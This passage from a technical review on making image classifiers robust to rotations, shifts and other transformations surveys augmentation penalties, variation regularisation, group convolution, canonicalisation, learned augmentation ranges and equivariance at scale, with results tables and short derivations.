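Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) combined the objectives in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, training on random or worst-of-10 copies and adding a penalty for the difference between the network's outputs on each copy and its original. The penalty in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another.

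They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the same rotations, shifts and 775-point grid as Engstrom and colleagues. For some networks they also tried a finer grid of 7,500 points, which lowered accuracy only slightly.

| Training | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
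| Random copies | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Random copies, penalty | 96.23% | 90.92% | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst of 10 | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of 10, penalty | 96.13% | 92.71% | 90.41% | 77.47% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training cut the grid error on CIFAR-10 from 28.83% to 22.53%, a relative reduction of 22%, compared with 24% on SVHN. Training on random copies with the penalty gave a slightly lower grid error than worst-of-10 training without it, and it needs no search. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 brought little further gain and took about three times as long.

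Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised methods a little. But these methods beat the others over a wide range of $\lambda$, so this choice can't explain the whole gain.

Gradient search worked well for training, although it misses most harmful rotations in testing. One CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient search and a penalty reached 78.93% accuracy on the grid, while a network with built-in symmetry under quarter-turns and flips, trained on random rotations, reached 71.64%.

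### When robustness costs no accuracy

Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to transformations need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The images divide into separate sets, each containing versions of one image. No image belongs to two sets.
2. Within a set, every version has the same label, or the same probabilities of each label if the label is uncertain.
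3. The network can represent any invariant function, and there is unlimited training data.

Let $f^*$ be the classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss. The best answer for an image depends only on its label probabilities, which are the same throughout its set, so $f^*$ gives the same answer throughout the set. Its worst-case loss therefore equals its ordinary loss. For any other classifier $f$,

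$$L_{\text{worst}}(f)\;\ge\;L_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\;\ge\;L_{\text{ordinary}}(f^*)\;=\;L_{\text{worst}}(f^*).$$

The first step holds because the loss on the worst version of an image is at least as high as the loss on the original. So $f^*$ has the lowest loss by both measures, and no trade-off is necessary.

The SVHN results fit the theorem. House numbers naturally vary in tilt, so learning to ignore small rotations also helps with ordinary test images, and worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy by 0.65 points. On CIFAR-10, the same training lowered it by 1.7 points. The theorem doesn't cover finite datasets or networks of limited size, so this drop doesn't contradict it.

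The trade-offs known for ℓp perturbations don't contradict it either, because such perturbations break the first two conditions. The sets of images within ℓp distance ε of two different photographs can overlap, so the perturbations don't divide the images into separate groups. The two photographs can also have different labels. In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, a small ℓ∞ change makes the weak features of an input labelled +1 look like those of an input labelled −1. A classifier that withstands this attack has to ignore those features, which makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

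Real rotation tests don't fully meet the first condition. The theorem's sets contain only versions that occur in the data, but the experiments rotate each photograph by up to 30 degrees from its original angle. A house number that already leans by 20 degrees can therefore lean by 50 after rotation. The theorem also covers only one family of transformations at a time, so it doesn't rule out a conflict between rotations and ℓ∞ perturbations.

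### Outside the trained range

None of the three objectives includes copies from beyond the chosen range, so training does not directly prepare the network for them. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, measured the effect of exceeding the training range for pixel perturbations on CIFAR-10. A network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 withstood 47.5% of attacks at that budget, but 28.1% at 12/255. For a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the rate fell from 66.7% to 34.7% when the attack budget doubled.

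A larger budget can only lower worst-case accuracy, but the drop between 8/255 and 12/255 is steep for a difference of four brightness steps. Robustness also falls when the starting images are unfamiliar. In Chaman and Dokmanić's tests, the network trained on shifted copies became much less consistent under the same shifts when the images were upside down.

Training on a range of transformations somewhat wider than the one expected at test time is an easy precaution, and it slightly improved most of Engstrom and colleagues' results. But a wide enough range will change the correct labels of some images.

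### Classes that lose accuracy

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. If an augmentation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and lowered it by 10 points on the other 100, the average would rise by 0.8 points.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) describes 2022 ImageNet experiments by Balestriero and colleagues in which cropping and colour changes affected classes unequally. Geiping and colleagues describe the finding as a tendency to sacrifice some classes for gains on others.

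This kind of harm can arise when a transformation preserves the label for one class but not for another. A tight crop of a zebra still shows stripes, but a tight crop of a laptop may show only its keyboard, and a network that learns to label this picture "laptop" will make more mistakes on a separate "keyboard" class. Flipping traffic signs, which reduced accuracy in *CURE-TSR*, is an extreme case. If this is the cause, the developer could vary the strength of the transformation by class, but would first have to check each class's accuracy.

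*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) suggests comparing the range of class accuracies with and without augmentation. A wider range with augmentation means that some classes benefit disproportionately. The paper also proposes a training method that reduced this widening in tests on five datasets.

### Many families

Worst-case training takes more computation with each extra family of transformations. Trying ten settings from each of five families takes 50 trial copies per image at every step, while trying every combination of those settings takes $10^5$, or 100,000. In joint training on ℓ∞ and spatial attacks, leaving out the combinations can leave a network weak against them. Training also doesn't cover a family that nobody thought to include, however much computation it uses.

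Dai and colleagues address this problem with variation regularisation. They train against one family, the source, and also penalise the network if its features vary much within that family. Smaller variation there should also mean smaller variation under attacks the network has never met. For a feature extractor $h$ and the set $N(x)$ of images that an attack can make from $x$, they define variation as

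$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

The objective is the worst-case loss over the source family $S$ plus $\lambda V(h,S)$. The penalty $V(h,S)$ compares the two copies that are furthest apart, whereas Yang and colleagues' penalty compares a copy with the original.

Dai and colleagues prove that moving from $S$ to a broader target family $T$ raises the loss by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The developer can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so they also need a function $s$, with $s(0)=0$, that satisfies $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every network the training could produce. They prove that one exists for linear features with bounded sensitivity and ℓp attacks, but for neural networks they provide only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 per source family, variation under four broader ℓp attacks stayed below a straight line with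 a fairly small slope.

The guarantee fails for some pairs of families. If the source is rotation, a network can be exactly invariant to it, with $V(h,S)=0$, and still respond strongly to pixel changes. No function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ can then bound the variation under a target that includes pixel changes. The basic argument against transfer between families therefore still applies to variation regularisation, but the method helps when the families affect a network's features in related ways.

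The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the training attack. The displacement attack moves pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts. "All attacks" also includes a larger ℓ2 budget and colour changes.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | Displacement | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
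| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞ with variation penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2 with variation penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The gains against displacement are large given that neither network trained on displaced pixels. But the ℓ∞ network lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images, and both networks still failed on about seven in eight images when the attacker could choose from the whole list. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy, the extra computation and the looseness of their bounds.

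Training on a broader source family can improve robustness as much as adding the penalty. Dai and colleagues also used perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by a learned measure of how similar two images look. At a small budget, the penalty raised accuracy against a similar list of attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. At twice that budget, training without the penalty reached 27.8%, and the penalty added 1 percentage point.

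### Augmentations from outside the test family

Geiping and colleagues found that training can also help a network handle a family of transformations when the added transformations don't belong to that family. They took one image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and rotated each by many angles, using some rotations for training and others for testing. The network had to identify which of the ten images it was given. The researchers then added horizontal flips or random crops, which rotation can't produce, to the training images.

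Both additions improved accuracy on the unseen rotations, and crops improved it greatly. Crops also improved accuracy on rotated versions of new CIFAR-10 images. Geiping and colleagues attribute these gains to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the network's weights raise the loss less. They think random augmentation leads to these solutions by keeping training noisy in its later stages. They measured both the noise and the flatness, and flatter networks tended to gain more from the weaker augmentations.

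This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't judge an augmentation only by whether it resembles the test. But the training set had only ten original images, so almost any added variety might have helped. The test also measured average accuracy over rotations, which can be high even when a network fails at the worst angle for most images. Mintun and colleagues' work on corruptions suggests that similarity to the test still affects how much an augmentation helps.

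### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Few developers can retrain a model like CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, but many can fine-tune one. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures so that its output vectors would change less under JPEG compression. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the new one and $P(x)$ a compressed copy, the objective is the average over the images of

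$$-\cos\big(f'(x),f'(P(x))\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards similar vectors for the two copies, and the second rewards staying close to the original model. The table shows why both are necessary. The radius measures how far an image's output vectors spread across compression levels, so a smaller radius means the output is more stable.

| Weight λ | Radius | Accuracy on uncompressed images |
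|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

With no weight on the second term, the model became extremely consistent, but its accuracy fell close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The first term is smallest when every picture gets the same vector, much as a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly invariant. With $\lambda = 1$, the radius shrank by about a quarter and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The vectors became steadier under the one change used in fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the model recognizes rotated or shifted pictures better.

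Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, penalised changes in the evidence a network relies on, instead of changes in its output. If a network recognises a motorcycle by its wheels, it should still rely on the wheels when the picture is flipped. The method works in three steps:

1. Divide the picture into 16 regions and reveal them one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the network's answer. Stop when the answer's probability reaches 0.7.
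2. Transform the picture and the list of chosen regions together.
3. Penalise the network if another region would now rank above the corresponding one at any step, or if the chosen regions no longer bring the probability to 0.7.

The penalty applies only to pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area. Otherwise it could reinforce bad evidence.

| Network | Unaltered | Crop | Rotation | Affine | Scale |
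|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.34% | 72.58% | 67.65% | 77.82% | 75.82% |
| ResNet-50 with penalty | 80.22% | 72.61% | 68.34% | 78.45% | 76.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75% | 78.07% | 75.38% | 80.04% | 78.89% |
| ConvNeXt-B with penalty | 83.45% | 77.94% | 75.22% | 80.83% | 79.71% |

These gains on ImageNet are small. ResNet-50 lost 12.7 points under rotation, and the penalty recovered 0.7 of them. ConvNeXt-B did slightly worse on crops and rotations.

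The penalty had a larger effect on the evidence itself. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, a score measuring how much the chosen regions overlap before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points. The score is also lower for larger regions, and in a related test on all 1,000 classes the penalty shrank the highlighted area from 55% of the picture to 31%. Some of the rise may therefore come from the regions being smaller rather than changing less under a flip. The method increased the time for each pass through ImageNet from 2.6 hours to 5.4.

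## Building in or learning a symmetry

A classifier trained on transformed images may still give different answers for different copies of the same image. A designer who knows which group of transformations leaves the label unchanged may be able to use a classifier that is invariant to that group before any training. If the right transformations or their range are unknown, an algorithm can try to learn them along with the classifier.

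### Averaging over a group

Take any classifier $f$ that outputs probabilities and any finite group $G$ with $|G|$ members. The averaged classifier is

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx).$$

If the image is first transformed by some member $h$, then

$$\bar f(hx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(ghx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'\in G} f(g'x)=\bar f(x).$$

The middle step works because $h$ has an inverse, so as $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ also takes the value of every member exactly once. With quarter-turns, for example, a photograph and its sideways copy produce the same four images in a different order.

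Averaging a network's outputs over the four quarter-turns of an image guarantees the same answer at all four angles, but that answer may be wrong. Suppose a cat-and-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an upright cat and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for the other three angles. The average is 0.4, so the averaged classifier predicts "dog" at all four angles, including the one the original network got right.

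The proof also fails when the average covers only a limited range of angles. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of averaging over rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. For an upright image the average covers −90 to 90 degrees, but for a copy turned by 90 degrees it covers 0 to 180, so half of the images in the average are different. Turning the input by 10 degrees replaces only 10 of the 180 degrees, so the averaged probability can change by at most 10/180, or about 0.06. The smoothed classifiers that Li and colleagues certified for shifts depend on the same kind of overlap.

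### Group convolution

Averaging runs the whole network once for every member of the group, and the runs share nothing until the end. Cohen and Welling instead built the group into each layer. For quarter-turns, their network works like this:

1. The first layer makes four copies of each filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and slides each copy over the image. This gives four feature maps per filter, one for each direction.
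2. Each filter in the second layer has four planes of weights, one for each direction. To turn such a filter by 90 degrees, the layer turns every plane and also moves it on to the next direction. It again uses all four turned copies.
3. Later layers repeat the second step.
4. After the last convolution, the network keeps the largest of the four directions' values at each position.

The edge filter from the section on rotations, with weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, shows what the first layer does:

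| Copy of the filter | Edge that is dark on the left | The same edge after a quarter-turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 |
| 180° | −3 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −3 |

Turning the edge shifts the four responses by one place without changing their values. An ordinary layer has only the first row, where the response drops from 3 to 0.

In symbols, let $g$ be a quarter-turn combined with a shift, and let $\psi$ be the filter. The first layer computes

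$$[x\star\psi](g)=\sum_{y} x(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y),$$

where $y$ runs over the pixels. If $u$ transforms the image, its value at $y$ becomes $x(u^{-1}y)$, and relabelling the pixels gives

$$\sum_y x(u^{-1}y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y)=\sum_y x(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}uy)=[x\star\psi](u^{-1}g).$$

Every response therefore moves to a new position and keeps its value. Ordinary convolution is the special case where $g$ is only a shift.

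Cohen and Welling tested the design on rotated MNIST, which has 10,000 training digits and 50,000 test digits turned by random angles. They halved the number of filters so that the networks had about the same number of weights.

| Network | Error on rotated MNIST |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 5.03% |
| Group convolution, keeping only the largest direction after every layer | 3.21% |
| Group convolution, keeping only the largest direction at the end | 2.28% |

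The best earlier result was 3.98%. The middle row shows that making features invariant too soon hurts performance. A layer that keeps only the strongest direction loses the information needed to distinguish parallel strokes from perpendicular ones.

The guarantee covers only quarter-turns, but the test digits are rotated by any angle, so the network still has to learn the angles in between from data. Using a group with more rotations leaves smaller gaps between the covered angles. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses a network built for eight rotations, which is exactly equivariant at multiples of 45 degrees and approximately equivariant at other angles. On a pixel grid, even a 45-degree rotation causes some blurring.

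Group convolution also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually upright. Adding quarter-turns and flips to the layers of a 44-layer network lowered its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When training included flipped and slightly shifted copies, the same change lowered the error only from 5.61% to 4.94%, so this augmentation had already provided much of the benefit. Cohen and Welling conclude that a dataset need not be fully symmetric for the method to help. One likely reason is that edges and textures appear in every orientation, even if whole animals don't.

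### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. A function $h$ replaces each image with one member of its orbit, and it must choose the same member whichever image in the orbit it receives:

$$h(x)\in\{gx : g\in G\}, \qquad h(gx)=h(x).$$

Then $f(h(gx))=f(h(x))$ for any classifier $f$. One way to build $h$ is to score every image and let $h(x)$ be the lowest-scoring image in the orbit of $x$. Images in the same orbit all lead to the same choice, unless two images tie for the lowest score. Adaptive polyphase sampling applies this idea to shifts by picking the grid with the largest sum of squares.

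The classifier should also recognise the chosen pose. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, use scores developed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A low score means an image resembles the training data, so searching for the lowest score should turn a sideways letter upright. They compared about twenty scores and nine search methods. The best scores measured the distance from an image's features to those of stored training images or to class averages. The best search method overall sampled transformations across the whole range, then refined the most promising ones by following gradients.

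The table compares this method with retraining on transformed copies. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, TU Berlin contains sketches, and ModelNet10 contains 3D objects represented as sets of points. The transformed 2D test images are rotated by any angle, sheared and resized, while the ModelNet10 objects are only rotated.

| Data | Retrained, original | Retrained, transformed | Canonicalised, original | Canonicalised, transformed |
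|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| EMNIST | 83.2% | 82.1% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| TU Berlin | 42.4% | 40.7% | 34.0% | 28.1% |
| ModelNet10 | 80.1% | 83.9% | 60.6% | 59.6% |

Retraining did better than canonicalisation in every test, and networks with built-in symmetry did better still on transformed EMNIST characters (83.9%) and ModelNet10 objects (87.8%). Canonicalisation is therefore mainly useful for classifiers that can't be retrained. On a test with ImageNet objects rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, while averaging the network's outputs over 16 rotations raised it to 54.9%.

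The canonicalised classifiers lost accuracy on original images because the search transformed every input, including images that were already upright. An unnecessary turn or stretch distorts the features and can cause an error. Lindner and colleagues added two gates. The first sends an image to the search only if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, chosen on a validation set. The second accepts the transformed image only if its score is lower than the original's. With the gates, the classifiers kept most of their accuracy on original images but gained less on transformed ones, because some of those also fell below the threshold and so skipped the search.

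Gating also gives up exact invariance. If an upright photograph and a copy tilted by 10 degrees both score below $\tau$, both go straight to the classifier, which may label them differently.

A familiar-looking pose can also be the wrong one. An upside-down 6 looks like an ordinary 9, so it may pass the first check and be labeled "9". Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee the correct pose. Their method also requires the user to specify the transformations in advance, and its standard search used the equivalent of 60 runs of the classifier per image.

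### Learning the range of a transformation

A designer may know that small rotations preserve the label without knowing where "small" ends. Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, learns the limit during training. To learn a rotation range $\theta$, it draws a random number $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1 and rotates the training image by $\epsilon\theta$. Because the angle is a smooth function of $\theta$, the algorithm can compute how the loss would change if $\theta$ grew or shrank, and it adjusts $\theta$ together with the network's weights $w$. For one image with label $y$, the objective is

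$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\ell(f_w(R_{\epsilon\theta}x),y)\big]-\lambda\theta^2.$$

The second term favors wider ranges of rotation. Without it, rotating the images would not lower the training loss, since a flexible network can fit upright 6s alone as well as it can fit both upright and tilted ones. Widening the range barely changes the training loss until the range includes harmful rotations, and then the loss rises.

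Suppose the training loss is 0.02 for every range up to 45 degrees and then rises by 0.01 per degree. (These numbers are invented, and the reward here is proportional to the range instead of its square.) With no reward, every range from 0 to 45 degrees is equally good. A reward of either 0.001 or 0.005 per degree makes 45 degrees the best choice, because beyond that the loss rises faster than the reward. This explains why Benton and colleagues found that the exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little.

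Augerino learned different amounts of invariance for different tasks. On rotated MNIST, it learned the full circle of rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. A second dataset put upright and upside-down pictures of a video-game character in different classes, with each picture tilted by up to 45 degrees from one of those positions. A picture already tilted by 45 degrees can turn another 45 before it reaches the boundary between the classes, and Augerino learned a range of 45 degrees. In a third task, the network had to predict how far a face had been turned, so any random rotation would make the label wrong. The learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, or less than 0.2 degrees. A network with built-in invariance to all rotations failed the last two tasks because its output is the same at every angle.

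On CIFAR-10, Augerino's accuracy was 93.81% with four transformed copies per image and 92.22% with one, compared with 92.64% for an ordinary fixed set of augmentations. Its advantage over fixed augmentation therefore depended on averaging several copies as well as on the learned ranges.

*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) confirms that the reward matters. Its method, AugNet, tended to cancel all transformations when trained without a reward. With Augerino's reward in place of its own, AugNet missed the correct angle on the video-game data, so the reward has to suit the way the algorithm represents the transformations.

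Augerino also applies the same range of transformations to every image, which *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) identifies as a limitation. A handwritten 0 can turn much further than a 6 before its label changes. The loss rises as soon as 6s start to look like 9s, so those two digits can limit the rotations for all ten.

### Learning which transformations to use

Transformed Risk Minimization, the framework of Chatzipantazis and colleagues, chooses the classifier and the distribution of transformations together to minimise the average loss on transformed images. Their algorithm, SCALE, applies up to seven transformations in sequence. It learns the probability of applying each one and, for those with an adjustable size, such as rotation, the range. The probabilities let SCALE handle transformations such as flips, which have no range to adjust.

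SCALE also needs a reward for variety, or it would learn to leave every image unchanged. Chatzipantazis and colleagues derived this reward from a bound on the loss on new images. The bound adds a penalty for each departure from a broad starting distribution, in which nearly every transformation is used at its full range. For a rotation that is always applied, narrowing the range from $A$ to $\alpha$ adds $\ln(A/\alpha)$ to the penalty before weighting, so a cut from 180 to 18 degrees adds 2.3. With their settings, never rotating adds 4.6, while never flipping adds only 0.68 because the starting distribution already leaves about half of the images unflipped.

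On ordinary MNIST, SCALE learned rotations of up to about 0.31 radians (18 degrees) in either direction and dropped half-turns and horizontal flips. It kept small changes of size, shearing and cropping. On rotated MNIST, it kept rotations and half-turns but dropped flips and crops, and it reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for Augerino on the same network. These choices fit what people know about digits, such as that a mirrored 3 is wrong, although the algorithm was not given this knowledge.

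Learning the distribution was less useful on natural images. The table gives accuracies for one type of network, without averaging over copies at test time. Ordinary training took five hours.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92.2% | 73.1% | None |
| Augerino, with flips added | 95.7% | 79.4% | 1 hour |
| SCALE | 96.7% | 82.7% | 1.5 hours |
| TrivialAugment | 97.2% | 83.1% | 1 hour |

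TrivialAugment picks transformations at random and learns nothing about them, but it slightly outperformed SCALE when both used the same set of transformations. SCALE's lead over Augerino seems to come mostly from how it combines transformations, because SCALE still scored 96.6% on CIFAR-10 when it used Augerino's reward instead of its own.

The learned ranges also measure what helps a particular network train, which can differ from the true symmetry of the data. Finding out how far a digit can be rotated before people misread it still requires human judgments.

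### Changes with no formula

SCALE and Augerino choose among transformations that a programmer has already written. No short formula turns a clear street scene into a snowy one. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generative network to do it, using unlabelled pictures taken in each condition. The result is a function $G(x,\delta)$ that redraws image $x$, with the setting $\delta$ controlling details such as how heavy the snow is. They then train the classifier on difficult redrawn versions of each image:

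$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(f_w(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

If $G(x,\delta)$ is $x+\delta$ with a limit on the size of $\delta$, this is ordinary adversarial training. If $G$ rotates the image by $\delta$ degrees, it is worst-case training on rotations.

The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the baselines for networks trained on ImageNet and tested on parts of ImageNet-C, including changes in snow, frost, brightness and contrast. Robey and colleagues could also apply two generators in succession, such as those for contrast and fog, to prepare a classifier for both changes at once. Some generators worked on datasets that they had not been trained on, so a developer might train a snow generator on one collection of road signs and use it with another.

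The gains depend on having pictures of the new condition, such as snow, to train the generator, though the pictures need no labels. A generator can also change more than the weather. When it redraws a speed limit sign, it might turn a 30 into an 80, and the classifier would then train on a wrong label. Rotation by a known angle doesn't carry this risk. Robey and colleagues found that better generators made the classifiers more robust.

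### Extending a symmetry from one class to another

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether ordinary networks that have seen some classes of object at every angle can recognise another class at an angle missing from its training images. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5. The networks saw the 5 at seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight.

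A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the kinds they had trained on, but were much less accurate on the upright 5s, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy improved when the experimenters used more angles, spaced closer together.

To explain this, Perin and Deny use a theory of infinitely wide networks, which predict a label from a fixed measure of similarity between images. The simplest case has two classes, A and B, each with one image in two poses. The correct output is +1 for A and −1 for B, and one image of A is missing from training. Suppose an image has similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to the other pose of its own class and $a$ to each image of the other class. Their formula for the prediction error is

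$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle},$$

where the λs are the strengths of the different frequencies in the pattern of similarities, $\lambda_N$ belongs to the fastest alternation between the classes, and the angle brackets denote an average. In this case the four strengths are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N=1-2a+b$. The network gets the missing image right if the error is below 1.

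| Invented case | $a$ | $b$ | Error | Output for the missing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, very different poses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.02 | −2.02 (wrong) |
| Distinct classes, similar poses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 (right) |

Training includes both poses of B in each case, but the network doesn't generalize the rotation from B to A. It succeeds only when the missing image lies close enough to the other images of its class. More angles helped with the digits for the same reason, since the nearest 5s were then only slightly tilted.

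The theory matched the results of several ordinary networks of finite width but was too crude for a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't already built into their design.

Speicher and colleagues found more favourable results. They trained networks on transformed cut-out objects, then measured how much the networks' features changed when new objects underwent the same transformations. In most cases, much of the learned invariance carried over to the new objects, but invariance could harm performance on a new task that didn't require it.

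The two results are compatible because the tests withhold different data and measure different things. Speicher and colleagues trained their networks on each training object under the full set of transformations, so no pose was linked to particular classes. In the digit experiment, no upright training image was a 5. A small change in features can also be enough to cross the boundary between a 5 and a 3.

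### Transformers that learn rotations

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, tested which symmetries small transformers can learn from a limited number of transformed copies of three-dimensional objects, represented as sets of points. The transformers learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size from few copies. Transformations that alter angles, such as shearing, required many more copies, and accuracy was still lower. On ModelNet10, combinations of rotations and shifts were harder to learn than either alone.

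They also trained transformers on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The learned invariance extended beyond the trained range, unlike the robustness of the CIFAR-10 networks that faced larger perturbations than they had trained on. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trace the result for rotations to the attention step. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the coordinates of two points, attention compares them through a score of the form $x_i^\top B x_j$, where training sets the matrix $B$. When $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product, which no rotation $R$ can change:

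$$(Rx_i)\cdot(Rx_j)=x_i\cdot x_j.$$

A transformer can therefore become invariant to every rotation by learning one simple matrix. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns hardly changed when the experimenters rotated new objects.

The transformer can learn the symmetry through a simple matrix because it receives coordinates as numbers. Rotating a photograph moves brightness values to other pixels and changes the contents of each patch, so a vision transformer has no equally simple matrix to learn.

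### Built-in symmetry at large scale

Large training sets have weakened the case for building symmetry into a network. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had equivariant layers. As Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe, AlphaFold 3 replaced that constraint with data augmentation, and other scientific models have followed. Equivariant layers are harder to program, and they can hurt performance when a symmetry is only approximate. The argument for keeping them is that a network with the right symmetry has fewer wrong functions to rule out, which should save computation however much data there is.

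In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested both arguments on simulated collisions between solid objects. A transformer had to predict the objects' positions at the next moment from their positions at the previous two. They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions.

When training data were limited, the equivariant model was more accurate than a standard one trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap with enough training epochs. The comparison by computation used practically unlimited data and budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget, so its advantage showed no sign of disappearing with scale.

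Those budgets count theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, so a developer who pays for computing by the hour might still prefer the standard model until better software is available.

The collision task also favours equivariance because its symmetry is exact. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. Photographs have only an approximate left-right symmetry and no full rotational symmetry, so the result is weaker evidence about classifiers of photographs. It is more relevant to microscope and satellite images, in which no direction is special.

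### Changes outside the family

Each method covers only the family of transformations that a designer supplied or an algorithm could infer. Group convolution for quarter-turns gives no guarantee for changes of size, and a canonicaliser that searches over rotations can't remove fog. Augerino can drop a transformation from its list but can't add one. Robey and colleagues' method needs examples of the change, so it can't cover a condition that nobody has photographed.

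Adversarial perturbations are a harder case, because the smallest group that contains them can turn any image into any other. Averaging or canonicalising over that group would therefore produce the same output for every image. Learning a range of pixel noise, as Augerino learns a range of angles, wouldn't work either. Networks withstand a lot of random noise, so the range could grow wide while the sampled noise still missed the rare perturbations that an attack would find.

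Built-in symmetry could still help indirectly. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that it makes a network's output change more smoothly, which should make small perturbations less harmful. The paper combines ordinary layers with layers equivariant to rotation and scale, and tests the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It uses two attacks, PGD and the faster, single-step FGSM. Both are weaker tests than AutoAttack, so a more thorough search might find adversarial examples that they missed.

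A smoother output is also not enough to make a classifier robust, as the earlier example of the white and black dots shows. If the linear classifier that uses only the dot's pixel is averaged over all shifts of a 28 × 28 image, its score changes 28 times more slowly under the worst ℓ2 perturbation. But the dot's score falls by a factor of 784, so the classifier becomes 28 times easier to fool. The trained networks that Singla and colleagues found less robust were invariant to shifts, whereas those in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* had layers equivariant to rotation and scale. The effect of built-in symmetry on ℓp robustness may therefore depend on the symmetry and on which features it makes the network lose.
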